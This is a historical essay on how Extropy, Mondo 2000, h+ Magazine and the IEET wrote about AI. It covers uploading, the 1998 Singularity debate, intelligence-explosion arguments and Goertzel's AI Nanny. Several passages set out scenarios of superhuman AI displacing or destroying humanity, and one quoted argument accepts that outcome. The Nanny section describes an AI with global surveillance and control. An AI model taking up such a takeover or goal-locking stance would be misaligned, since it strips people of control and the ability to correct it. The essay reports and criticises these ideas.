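# h+ Magazine and earlier transhumanist media on AI: Extropy, Mondo 2000 and the IEET

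## What were these four publications, and which people connected them?

h+ Magazine was a magazine about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. The membership organisation Humanity+ launched it in October 2008. Three other outlets had covered much of the same ground before it: *Extropy*, a journal that began in 1988; *Mondo 2000*, a glossy cyberculture magazine of the 1990s; and the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that dates from 2004. All four wrote, among much else, about machines that might one day outthink people.

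Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow task. The Singularity is a predicted point when greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Friendly AI is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it rewrites itself.

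### Dates, owners and editors

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of Extropy in 1988. The magazine ran for 17 print issues, the last in 1996, and returned as a website on 14 February 1998. In *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading*, More (1998) joked that it had "passed beyond its physical form" and uploaded itself. The web version dropped separate issues, and More promised to add new articles as they came in. He signed the notice as both editor-in-chief and president of the Extropy Institute, the organization behind the magazine. Four years later he relaunched it. In *EXTROPY*, More (2002) announced a "problem-solving focus", a new subtitle (*The Journal of Transhumanist Solutions*) and a new editor, Ziana Astralos, who worked under him as editor-in-chief.

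*Mondo 2000* came out of the Californian counterculture. R.U. Sirius, the pen name of Ken Goffman, started *High Frontiers* in 1984 as a magazine about drugs, with Morgan Russell as co-editor and publisher. As it covered computers more, he renamed it *Reality Hackers* in 1988 and *Mondo 2000* in 1989. The hacker Jude Milhon had joined as an editor by 1988. Fun City MegaMedia published *Mondo 2000* from Berkeley. Sirius left at the beginning of 1993, and Alison Bailey Kennedy, who wrote as Queen Mu, took over as editor-in-chief. The magazine closed in 1998 with its seventeenth issue. A blog revived the name in 2017 and went offline in 2025.

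The IEET is a non-profit institute rather than a magazine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes incorporated it in 2004, and Hughes has run it as executive director. It advocates technoprogressivism, the view that technical progress benefits people when democratic institutions regulate it and share its gains. It has published a blog, now on Substack, and a peer-reviewed journal, which began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2004. The journal published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), which traces the movement's ancestry.

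h+ Magazine has the most tangled record of the four, although its beginning is clear enough. The masthead of the first issue, H+ Magazine (2008), gives Humanity Plus as publisher, Sirius as editor-in-chief and D.C. Spensley as art director. Humanity+ had until then called itself the World Transhumanist Association, the name under which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in 1998. Boing Boing (2008) announced the magazine on 16 October as a web-based quarterly, free to download as a PDF. A day later KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008) named James Clement, a member of the Humanity+ board, as publisher. Clement wanted to reach "college-aged and young professionals" and hoped to be in print by the second or third issue.

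The publisher had changed by the second issue, Spring 2009. A press release from Better Humans LLC, which Nanowerk published as *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are* (2009), presented that issue as the company's own product. Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*, an entry in an online archive of underground media, also dates the change to that issue and gives a total of five issues, all edited by Sirius.

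Anarchivism's list of issue dates cannot be right, because it puts the second issue in Fall 2009, before the third in Spring 2009 and the fourth in Summer. Boing Boing's *New issue of h+, edited by R.U. Sirius, available for free download* (2009) carried Sirius's announcement of the second issue on 26 February, and IEET's *Spring edition of h+ magazine released* (2009) followed two days later. Mutantti's Finnish blog post *H+ Magazine #4* (2009), dated 9 September, called the fourth the Fall issue. That leaves Summer 2009 for the third, so the issues almost certainly came out in Fall 2008, then Spring, Summer, Fall and Winter 2009.

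How much of the magazine was printed is less certain. Anarchivism lists only one issue as having a print edition in shops. Sirius announced a limited printing for the second issue, and Mutantti expected one for the fourth. Both statements were made in advance, so one of those printings may never have happened.

### After the fifth issue

The magazine stopped on 1 June 2010. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) reported its return on 20 July as a redesigned website, again published by Humanity+. Biographies of Sirius often say his editorship ended in May 2010, most likely because they mistook the pause for his departure. KurzweilAI stated at the relaunch that he would remain as editor and quoted him on his plans for "various formats". Anarchivism also reports that he continued into the web-only period.

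His later departure is poorly documented. In June 2011 he started another transhumanist site, Acceler8or, and Technoccult's *New Blog From R.U. Sirius* introduced him as "current (?) editor of H+". The blogger followed his work closely but was unsure, so Humanity+ had probably not given any handover much publicity. An undated profile, Singularity Weblog's *R.U. Sirius*, describes the job in the past tense. The evidence suggests only that he left some time after July 2010, quite possibly before the middle of 2011.

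Anarchivism is the main source for what followed, but it gives little detail. It lists Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Ben Goertzel and "currently" Peter Rothman as chief editors of the website. The order looks chronological, since the then-current editor comes last, but the entry is undated and gives no dates for any of the four. It therefore doesn't establish when the site published its last article or whether the site is still online.

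### People in more than one place

The table keeps to people with a documented role: editors, officers, authors and board members.

| Person | Role elsewhere | Role at h+ Magazine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R.U. Sirius | Mondo 2000: co-founder, editor 1989–1993 | Editor from October 2008 to at least July 2010 |
| Paul McEnery | Mondo 2000: an editor, years unknown | Author, 2008 and 2009 |
| Douglas Rushkoff | Mondo 2000: writer; IEET: Fellow by 2009 | Contributor, 2009 |
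| Rudy Rucker | Mondo 2000: writer, co-editor of its 1992 anthology | Contributor, year unknown |
| John Shirley | Mondo 2000: writer for the revived site, after 2017 | Contributor, 2009 |
| Natasha Vita-More | Extropy: help with the web pages and graphics, 1998 | Columnist, 2008 |
| James Hughes | IEET: co-founder, executive director, from 2004 | On the publisher's board, 2008 |
| Nick Bostrom | IEET: co-founder, 2004; author in its journal, 2005 | On the publisher's board, 2008 |
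| Ben Goertzel | Humanity+: board member, 2008 | Author, 2008 and 2009; later chief editor |
| Michael Anissimov | Humanity+: board member, 2008 | Author, 2008; later chief editor |
| Max More | Extropy: co-founder and editor-in-chief, from 1988 | Not on the 2008 masthead |

McEnery's link is one of the stronger ones. He reviewed comics for the first issue of h+ and helped interview the novelist Charlie Stross, and his author's note in that issue calls him a former Mondo editor. Rushkoff is the only person here with a tie to three of the outlets. He wrote articles for Mondo, held a fellowship mentioned in IEET's July newsletter, *Emergence* (2009), and had a part in the second issue of h+. Hughes and Bostrom signed the board's welcome letter at the back of the first issue, which makes them part of the magazine's ownership but not its staff. Goertzel and Anissimov sat on the same board and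 also wrote for the magazine, so they tie h+ to its owner more than to any rival outlet.

Much of the first issue consists of interviews, so it seems to have more famous transhumanist contributors than it did. Pearce, Stross, the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey and the virtual-reality designer Mark Pesce were all interviewed. Pesce had written for Mondo, so he is easy to miscount as an author the two magazines shared. Stross told his interviewers that part of his novel *Accelerando* came from his time on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, so he drew on More's circle through the list rather than the magazine.

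The word "lineage" mostly fits Mondo 2000 and h+. Sirius edited both, a second Mondo editor wrote for both, and several Mondo contributors also wrote for h+. Boing Boing called h+ the "natural successor to Mondo 2000", and Sirius rated its second issue the "most fully realized" periodical he had worked on since Mondo's best days. But ten years separate the last Mondo from the first h+, fifteen separate Sirius's two editorships, and h+ did not inherit Mondo's title or company. The magazines also had different purposes. The Tonearm, introducing an interview with Sirius, recalls that Mondo covered transhumanism while poking fun at technoculture "and its champions", whereas h+ was funded by those champions.

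The word doesn't fit the other pairs well. Extropy and Mondo were contemporaries, and Vita-More is the only confirmed staff link between Extropy and h+. The IEET and h+ were more like siblings. The IEET advertised the second issue of h+ on its site by noting that the futurist Jamais Cascio had two pieces in it, and the writer of the IEET's May 2009 newsletter, also called *Emergence*, had just finished building the new Humanity+ website. Anarchivism's catalogue has a field for the publication that each title follows. The h+ entry has "NA" in that field and lists Mondo and Extropy only as associated publications.

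### The reception in 2008

Outsiders noticed the similarities among these projects at once, and not all of them liked what they saw. Mangu-Ward (2008), in *H+*, an amused short notice for the libertarian magazine Reason, recommended the "eyeball bling" along with "some serious essays". Pete Shanks was more critical, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering. Shanks (2008), in *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, argued that transhumanists kept relaunching one unpopular product, moving from Extropy, which had failed to catch on, to the World Transhumanist Association and now Humanity+, with the IEET and its journal alongside. He called these "closely overlapping groups of enthusiasts" and doubted that the autumn of a financial crash was a good time to rebrand the fantasies of the 1990s.

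He was right about the overlap, at least among the later organisations. Humanity+ was the World Transhumanist Association under a new name, and the two founders of the IEET sat on its board. His account of Extropy is weaker, because the Association was not simply Extropy rebranded. More and Morrow started Extropy, while Bostrom and Pearce started the Association, and More was still relaunching his magazine in 2002, four years after its supposed replacement appeared. Extropy and the Association also differed politically. More's 1998 list of topics included "spontaneous orders", a favourite idea of free-market economists, whereas libertarians and left-liberals fought openly within the Association in 2004, and it emerged leaning centre-left under Hughes.

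io9's *Can Futurism Escape the 1990s?* went after the content. The cover showed a computer-generated woman with reprogrammable make-up and a lip stud that doubled as her phone, and io9, a science-fiction and futurism site, asked why this looked so much like the future people had predicted in 1992. Its answer was that the wish had lasted while the date kept slipping. Longevity drugs, implanted phones and AI were all still supposed to be just around the corner, and readers would do better to plan for a future in jeans. AI is the item on that list where the scepticism has aged worst.

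Sirius conceded much of this. In an io9 interview, *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall*, he agreed that the tropes were "pretty much the same as they were in the '90s", and said that once you decide humans can be fundamentally improved, there are only so many places to go. He denied that the result was kitsch, though he could see why some might call it "a Mondo 2000 do-over". But he thought the people involved had changed. He said that investors and engineers now took the ideas seriously, that there was "a lot more emphasis now on caution and responsibility", and that transhumanists were running the Lifeboat Foundation, which monitors existential risks. He guessed that most transhumanists were by then moderate liberals. He was himself "a bit on the skeptical side" about the Singularity.

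His editorial in the first issue had set out a more sober aim than the cover suggests. He had been telling strangers that he worked on a transhumanist webzine, and none of them knew what he meant. He argued that unless someone connected the separate stories about genes, AI, implants and ageing, the public would experience them as "a series of isolated shocks". An addendum warned that the magazine would not always speak for Humanity+ and would print "dissenting views, darker visions, irreverent humor". Shanks found only "happy talk", which is a fair description of most of the first issue. Sirius's defence was that Humanity+ had hired him to emphasise transhumanism, and that if someone had hired him to edit a magazine about coming crises, people would be asking why he was so gloomy.

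Sirius also told io9 that he had put the first issue together months before the crash and that the next would deal with energy, water and scarcity. He largely kept that promise. The second issue, themed "Is The Future Cancelled", ran pieces on solar power from space, the financial crisis and the end of scarcity. He was also less detached from transhumanism than the jokes implied. According to the show notes for *December 17, 2008 Episode* (Cobb, 2008), a podcast recorded between the two issues, Sirius admitted, "possibly for the first time", that he was a transhumanist.

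## What did Extropy and Mondo 2000 say about artificial intelligence?

*Extropy* focused mainly on uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by simulating the brain, rather than on machines replacing people. It discussed AI mostly as something that uploaded people would have to compete with. Only a few people warned that superhuman AI might end humanity, and they did so late, chiefly in an online debate in 1998. *Mondo 2000*'s views on AI are harder to determine, because its documented interests were virtual reality and drugs.

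### Neural networks and *Mind Children*

Extropy explained some of the technology to its readers. Between the fourth and thirteenth issues, Simon D. Levy wrote a seven-part series on "neurocomputing", which started with simple neural networks and moved on to artificial life and genetic algorithms. In the second issue, More, writing under his earlier name, Max T. O'Connor, reviewed *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

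For years, that review was the hardest of these pieces to find. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) announced a nearly complete set of the early issues, and a reader who had scanned seven others still had no copy of number 2. Turing Church, a transhumanist website, has since posted a searchable set of all 17. More later printed two articles by Moravec and presumably admired him, but that doesn't establish what More thought of the book.

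Moravec's book described an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates the tissue. The patient presses a button to switch the imitation in and out. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the original cells and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty. Moravec argued that the program would be the same person because a person is a pattern, and the body constantly replaces its own matter. He expected a fast enough computer, running 10 trillion operations per second, to be affordable by 2030. This account comes from *Pattern Identity*, an undated essay on The Anarchist Library by a critic of uploading who also quotes several Extropy authors.

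### The arithmetic of uploading

In 1992 David Justin Ross described a gentler version of the operation in Extropy. Nanomachines injected into the blood would replace the neurons one at a time with artificial ones, and the neighbouring cells would not detect the change. Ross wanted the patient awake throughout, because otherwise nobody could be confident beforehand of surviving the procedure. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, suggested in the eleventh issue (1993) that surgeons could instead wait until the patient had died. He imagined a scientist asking the finished upload whether it thought it was someone else, and the upload answering "Nope, I'm me."

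The usual figures for Merkle's proposal are about 10¹⁸ bits of memory and 10¹⁶ operations per second. They come from an AI-generated abstract of the issue that More edited, so readers should check them against the article before relying on them. If they are right, Merkle's speed figure was a thousand times Moravec's. That is ten doublings, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, the two men disagreed by only about 15 years.

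The level of detail of the simulation made a bigger difference. According to The Anarchist Library, Merkle estimated that at some point between 2010 and 2020, the memory needed to record every atom in a brain would fill a little over 100 litres. A computer that simulated only the neurons, synapses and nerve impulses would fit into one cubic centimetre, about a hundred-thousandth of the space, but 2020 has passed and nobody has built one.

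Robin Hanson, later an economist, assumed uploading would succeed and asked how uploads would live. In 1994 he calculated that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that kept pace with movements 260 times faster than ours. The body would use 16 watts, enough to make it glow "like Tinkerbell" unless it lived underwater. Billions of such people could share one high-rise, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day.

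*Pattern Identity* accepted that copies of people might be possible but denied that anyone could move into one. Its best argument concerns Ross's waking patient. If the artificial neurons affect the cells around them just as the originals did, the patient will feel nothing unusual whether he is being transferred or killed, so his staying awake can't show which is happening. The argument seems right, and it removes the reassurance that both Ross's procedure and Moravec's button were meant to give. It doesn't show that the person dies, though, and it makes little difference to everyone else, who would have to deal with fast, tireless copies in either case.

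### Moravec's superminds

Moravec took the subject furthest in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). Extropy printed the essay in 1993, and it comes directly after More's editorial in the contents list of *Extropy n.2* (Extropy Institute, 1993).

Moravec began by predicting that robots would settle the universe, because human bodies are unsuited to space. As free territory ran out, the machines would compete by making better use of the matter they had, until all matter was computing something. He estimated that a human mind needs less than 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with a simulated body and surroundings 10¹⁸. A city of a million people would then need 10²⁴ bits. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so at 100 atoms per bit it could hold 10³⁰ such cities.

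He then asked how an uploaded human would earn a living there. Programs would buy memory and computing time with what they earned, and those that earned too little would shrink and disappear. "A human would likely fare poorly in such a cyberspace," he wrote. He argued that humans go mad without a body, so an upload would have to pay to simulate one and to translate every piece of data into something it could see or touch. He compared the upload to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A chess program has no such costs because it deals only in chess positions.

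Moravec's solution was for uploads to economise. An upload would first drop its simulated body, keeping only the sensations it noticed, and then buy better mental parts from the AIs. He concluded that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". People would survive mainly as memories, which the superminds might replay in such detail that the people in them would be alive again. He thought we were almost certainly living in one of these replays already.

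Moravec's scenario is the closest to human extinction in the Extropy articles whose contents are on record, and he described it without alarm. Nobody attacks anyone, but each upload makes a sensible purchase, and by the end no humans are left. A reader who cares about people as they now are could fairly call this a catastrophe. Moravec's premises allow that reading, since he gave no reason why people who hadn't uploaded would be left with enough to live on. Ben Goertzel, who later edited h+, noticed the same coolness in a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec what his robots would do to society. Goertzel called the exchange "somewhat disturbing" in *The Extropian Creed*.

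### The Extropian principles and nanarchy

More's philosophy made that future look attractive. He published the Extropian Principles in the sixth issue and revised them in the ninth and eleventh. By 1993 there were five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Someone who accepts the first two will see the change from human to something else as the goal. The fifth is an argument against letting any central authority control that change. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the Observer, McClellan (1995) summed up the group's message as an instruction "to stop fretting about the future", and added that they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

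Still, some contributors worried that nanotechnology might let a small group arm itself very quickly, and libertarians couldn't easily ask a world government to stop it. Their answer was "nanarchy", in which widely distributed autonomous machines under no one's command would enforce a rule against aggression. The abstract of the eleventh issue describes it as protection against military instability while civilisation expands fast after a Singularity. In the twelfth issue, Hanson, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo, Eric Drexler and a contributor named Dinkelacker debated it in a forum on automated police and defence.

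Nanarchy closely resembles the AI Nanny, the mildly superhuman guardian that Goertzel proposed in 2011, except that the Extropians wanted a police force with no government behind it. The appeal is that a machine that only stops attacks can't also raise taxes. But somebody has to define aggression in advance, in terms a machine can apply, and nobody can correct a system that nobody commands. The proposal works only if its designers have already solved the problem of giving powerful machines the right goals. Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, expected machines to do a million years of research in one year. At that speed, people would have little time to correct an error in the rules.

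### The 1998 debate on the Singularity

In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. He built on I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement.

Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity never stayed focused long enough to test the idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the Extropians' mailing list then argued about it for two weeks in September 1998. Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Hanson (1998) promised in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that excerpts would run in Extropy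 Online.

Most of the commentators thought Vinge had overstated something. Hanson doubted that intelligence would grow as fast as Vinge expected, because people make the easiest improvements first and each further gain may be harder to get than the last. He argued that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' problems had grown harder too. More, Extropy's editor, argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is the best evidence of More's position, and it is much more cautious than the magazine's reputation would suggest.

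Others disputed Vinge's claim that nobody can know what lies beyond the Singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a dominant AI couldn't break the laws of physics or solve certain problems efficiently. He added that it might not want to dominate us, and compared this to the way humans and bacteria both thrive. Damien Sullivan argued that any healthy human mind could follow any other mind's ideas, given enough time. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted that one group could get far enough ahead to rule everyone else, and noted that nuclear weapons had not given the United States that power.

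In 1998, Nick Bostrom came closest to the modern worry about AI, which later became his main subject. He thought that a superintelligence would keep whatever basic values its makers gave it, however intelligent it was. Its only goal might be to turn the universe into park benches. But he regarded this as an odd exception. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and thought it would take a serious mistake to give one unintended values.

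Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term Friendly AI a few years later, took the other side. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," he warned. He argued that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence will find them better than we can, and that if it destroys us, it will have had compelling reasons. He also thought it dangerous to give an AI fixed goals, since a machine told to serve humans might change what it meant by "humans" or "serve". The second argument has lasted, but the first depends on an AI wanting to do what is right once it knows what that is, and Bostrom's park benches are a direct counterexample.

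Vinge was more worried than most of his critics. He wrote that his Singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity", and that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". He imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each sure that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other, the race comes down to its last hours, and both take enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. Yudkowsky's essay moved him, but he was also suspicious of his own side, noting that many successful ideologies have called the same outcome both good and inevitable.

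He also said he would change his mind if programmers went on designing systems piece by piece. In that case, he would expect software to improve only with the logarithm of the hardware, so that each large increase in computing power produced a small increase in ability. If the most powerful systems instead came from methods closer to biology, and people had to describe them in biological terms, the Singularity was probably coming. Developers now train their largest AI systems instead of writing out the behaviour line by line, which is close to the second case.

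The discussion on the list ended in some frustration. On 15 September, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome and a future in which nobody learns to manage complex software as the second most likely. Hanson decided that Vinge would not defend his views on timing and stopped trying to keep the debate on them. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was still arguing with Yudkowsky on 18 September. When Yudkowsky said that Moravec, Drexler and many others shared his strong view of the Singularity, Hanson asked why he could then find no coherent published analysis of it.

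*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the thirteen commenters, including More, Hanson and Bostrom. It does not include Yudkowsky's, so readers of that book see a calmer debate than the list's readers did.

### *Mondo 2000*

Extropy's writers made their expectations of AI clear, but those of Mondo 2000's writers take some guessing. Anarchivism's *Mondo 2000* lists the magazine's topics as cyberpunk, "cyberdelia", technology, technophilia, cyberculture, virtual reality and drugs, with no entry for AI or robots. It isn't an index of articles, so it doesn't show whether Mondo covered Moravec, robotics or artificial life, or confirm an interview that Vinge supposedly gave in 1989. If that interview exists, it is most likely in the first issue, which also counted as the seventh *Reality Hackers*. Scans of all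 17 issues exist, so someone could check them for this coverage and the interview.

*Mondo 2000*'s writers included the novelists William Gibson, Bruce Sterling and Rudy Rucker, along with Robert Anton Wilson. Staff and contributors used names such as Queen Mu, St. Jude and Nan C. Druid. Bart Nagel, the art director, made surreal collages in Photoshop when the software was new. The magazine covered both virtual reality and smart drugs, and its tone was arch enough that *bOING bOING*, which shared several of its writers, parodied it in 1992 as *MONDO MONDO*.

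Both magazines covered drugs. In Extropy, Max More wrote about psychedelics in the third issue and the death of Timothy Leary, the champion of LSD, in the last, and in between he ran columns on Prozac and melatonin. The difference was that Extropy printed equations, estimates and numbered principles and invited readers to find errors in them, while Mondo sold a lifestyle in which the same technologies were exciting and slightly ridiculous.

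Extropy published conflicting answers to the question of what would happen to people once machines were smarter. Moravec thought people would gradually trade away their humanity. Max More expected the machines to join an economy that carried on as before, only faster, and Yudkowsky was ready to accept the end of humanity. No comparable argument from Mondo 2000 is on record. Its favourite technologies, drugs and virtual reality, change the user's mind and leave open the question of what an independent machine might do.

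*Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL*, a post on Mondo 2000's revived site, nonetheless claims "a pretty direct line" from today's Silicon Valley futurism back through *Wired* and the Extropians' list to Mondo. (TESCREAL is a critics' acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements.) That is plausible as a description of shared enthusiasm, but ideas about AI are much easier to trace to the Extropians' list than to Mondo. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about those ideas by name on the list in 1998.

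## How did h+ Magazine and the IEET treat the risks of AGI?

h+ Magazine had little to offer on AI when it started. Its main articles on the dangers came out in 2010 and 2011, and Ben Goertzel, who ran companies working on AI, wrote or co-wrote most of those on record. He accepted that advanced technology, AGI included, might kill everyone, and he still wanted people to build AGI, preferably soon and in the open. The IEET published several of his pieces too, although its own director, James Hughes, wanted governments to watch for dangerous machine minds and license them.

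### AI in the first issue

The contents page of the Fall 2008 issue of H+ Magazine lists 27 items, and only one, a two-page piece by Goertzel, is under the heading "AI". It described iCub, a humanoid robot whose plans anyone could copy and modify. He hoped that open-source development would do for robots what it had done for web browsers, and mentioned no dangers. Michael Anissimov, who later argued in the magazine that AI posed risks, wrote about ageing in this issue.

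The danger came up only in passing, in interviews about other things. Preston Estep, whose foundation offered prizes for devices that add to human memory, said that many very bright people had argued that self-improving AI could be catastrophic for humanity unless humans were an indispensable part of the system. He thought such AI was some way off, but he saw the logic of the argument, and his foundation wanted to connect brains to computers partly to keep people in control. Charlie Stross described an economy run by minds that predict their customers and suppliers too well for humans to trade with them. This economy resembles Moravec's cyberspace, and Stross was as calm as Moravec about humans being left out of it. He said, "We're human 1.0. We're not going there." A table of billionaires' "edgy projects" listed the Singularity Institute as the recipient of $500,000 from the investor Peter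 Thiel.

### The AGI-09 survey

The magazine took up the subject directly in February 2010 with *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), which reported a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference of AGI researchers in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 did AI research. Respondents were asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for human, solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

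Most respondents expected AGI fairly soon. The study, which also considered two earlier surveys, concluded that many informed people thought human-level AI likely around the middle of the century and plausibly sooner. Language models have passed versions of the Turing test since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave 2050 as the median expert's date for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

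Some of the side remarks have proved more accurate than the predicted dates. One respondent guessed that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader, which describes the early language models rather well. The group was mostly wrong about money. Most did not think $100 billion a year would make much difference, because they expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Companies have since spent more than that in a single year, and scale has driven much of the progress.

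Goertzel and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an AGI passed the Turing test. They asked this separately for an AGI built by an open-source project, by the US military and by a private company. Four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Four is a lot for a conference of people trying to build AGI, but the article doesn't give the other estimates or define a bad outcome, so the typical respondent's view is unknown. The Turing test was also a poor milestone, because models have passed it without any such disaster. Goertzel and colleagues also asked how to make AGI safe, but the article doesn't report the answers.

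### Yudkowsky and the "Scary Idea"

In July 2010 Anissimov interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for the magazine. *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* (Kevin, 2010), a post on the rationality forum Less Wrong, lists the interview's eight questions, including what Friendly AI means and why an AI that can modify itself would keep its original desires. The interview's full title refers to preventing the universe "From Being Turned Into Paper Clips". Yudkowsky had put the Singularity ahead of humanity in 1998, but by the time of the interview he shared the worry that Bostrom had illustrated with park benches.

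He had only an informal argument that most AIs with coherent goals will preserve those goals when they rewrite themselves, because an AI judges each change by the goals it already has. "If I could prove it formally I would know a great deal more," he said. Wei Dai, commenting under Kevin's post, objected that good goals can lead an AI to abandon them. If somebody offered a friendly AI an enormous benefit for humanity on condition that it turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, it should accept by its own friendly goals.

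That October, Goertzel used his blog to name the Institute's position the "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first having a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He didn't believe it, and he complained that nobody at the Institute had set out the argument rigorously.

He later explained in the IEET's journal why he thought proof was out of reach. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that it would take dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have never supplied. It might also take a formal model of the physical world, and physics has no complete theory to base one on. These are good reasons to doubt that a proof is coming, but not to think that an AGI without one is safe. If the Institute was right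 about the danger, the difficulty of finding a proof makes the situation worse.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

Goertzel agreed with the Institute that AI could improve very quickly. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), an essay Goertzel co-wrote in March, defended I. J. Good's prediction against a list of possible bottlenecks. Anders Sandberg had posted these to the Extropians' mailing list after a workshop at which people disagreed about how fast an AI could improve itself.

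The essay assumes that someone has already built an AGI that can understand its own design. The intelligence explosion begins when such a machine "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". It counts as an explosion if intelligence then rises to 100 or 1,000 times the human level, even if that takes a century. At 1,000 times the human level, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

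| Possible bottleneck | Why the essay rules it out |
| --- | --- |
| Economic growth and investment | A working prototype would attract money even in a stagnant economy, and governments would race to finish first. |
| Slow experiments | Laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce, not that nature is slow, so more intelligence should still speed things up. |
| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
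| Hardware demands | If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but costs would fall. |
| Bandwidth | Neurons signal about once a millisecond, which leaves electronics plenty of room to go faster. |
| Delays from the speed of light | Silicon could probably run a brain-like design 1,000 times faster before distance mattered. |

Loosemore and Goertzel also dismissed the idea that human-level intelligence needs a quantum computer. They saw no evidence for it, and thought such a requirement would only cause a delay while engineers built one.

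Half of these replies fall back on running the same mind on faster hardware if everything else fails. Hanson's 1998 objection that each improvement may be harder to find than the last is strongest against these replies, and the essay doesn't answer it. The reply about experiments is also weak. It shows that today's laboratories could use more scientists, but not that they could use a thousand times as much thought. The essay warns at the start against conclusions that "seem too firm", but ends by saying that the step from AGI to an intelligence explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt".

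The essay leaves the consequences to others and barely discusses whether the result would be good for people. It argues that nations might devote their whole economies to building the first superintelligence "before the other side does". It presents this race as a reason not to worry about funding, though Vinge had thought such a race could cause human extinction.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel developed his best-known proposal, the "AGI Nanny", gradually. In December 2010, *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (Goertzel, 2010) described an imagined world of small self-governing communities and raised the possibility that a benevolent superhuman AI could serve as its central government. By April 2011 he was using the phrase "AGI Nanny" in discussions with other people. In *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI*, Goertzel (2011) put the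 idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who agreed that humanity would need a "global immune system" against dangerous technology. Omohundro preferred many AI systems that keep one another in check, because a mistake in the design of a single ruler could quickly become irreversible. The same month, h+ published Goertzel's interview with Anissimov, who challenged his confidence that he could design a nanny that worked properly.

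The full version was on the IEET's site by September. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described an AGI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a vast number of robots, along with factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would be to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to stop anyone developing a technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inclined to avoid anything most humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and to avoid changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who told it that it had misunderstood its instructions.

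The Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. The delay was meant to give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted. If they still didn't know after two centuries, they could start the Nanny again. In the meantime, he wrote, the Nanny would slow progress to what Max More had called a Surge, which More had expected to happen without anyone enforcing it.

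The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor all this and prevent disasters.
4. Building a Nanny is significantly easier than building an AI that will reliably bring about a good Singularity.
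5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

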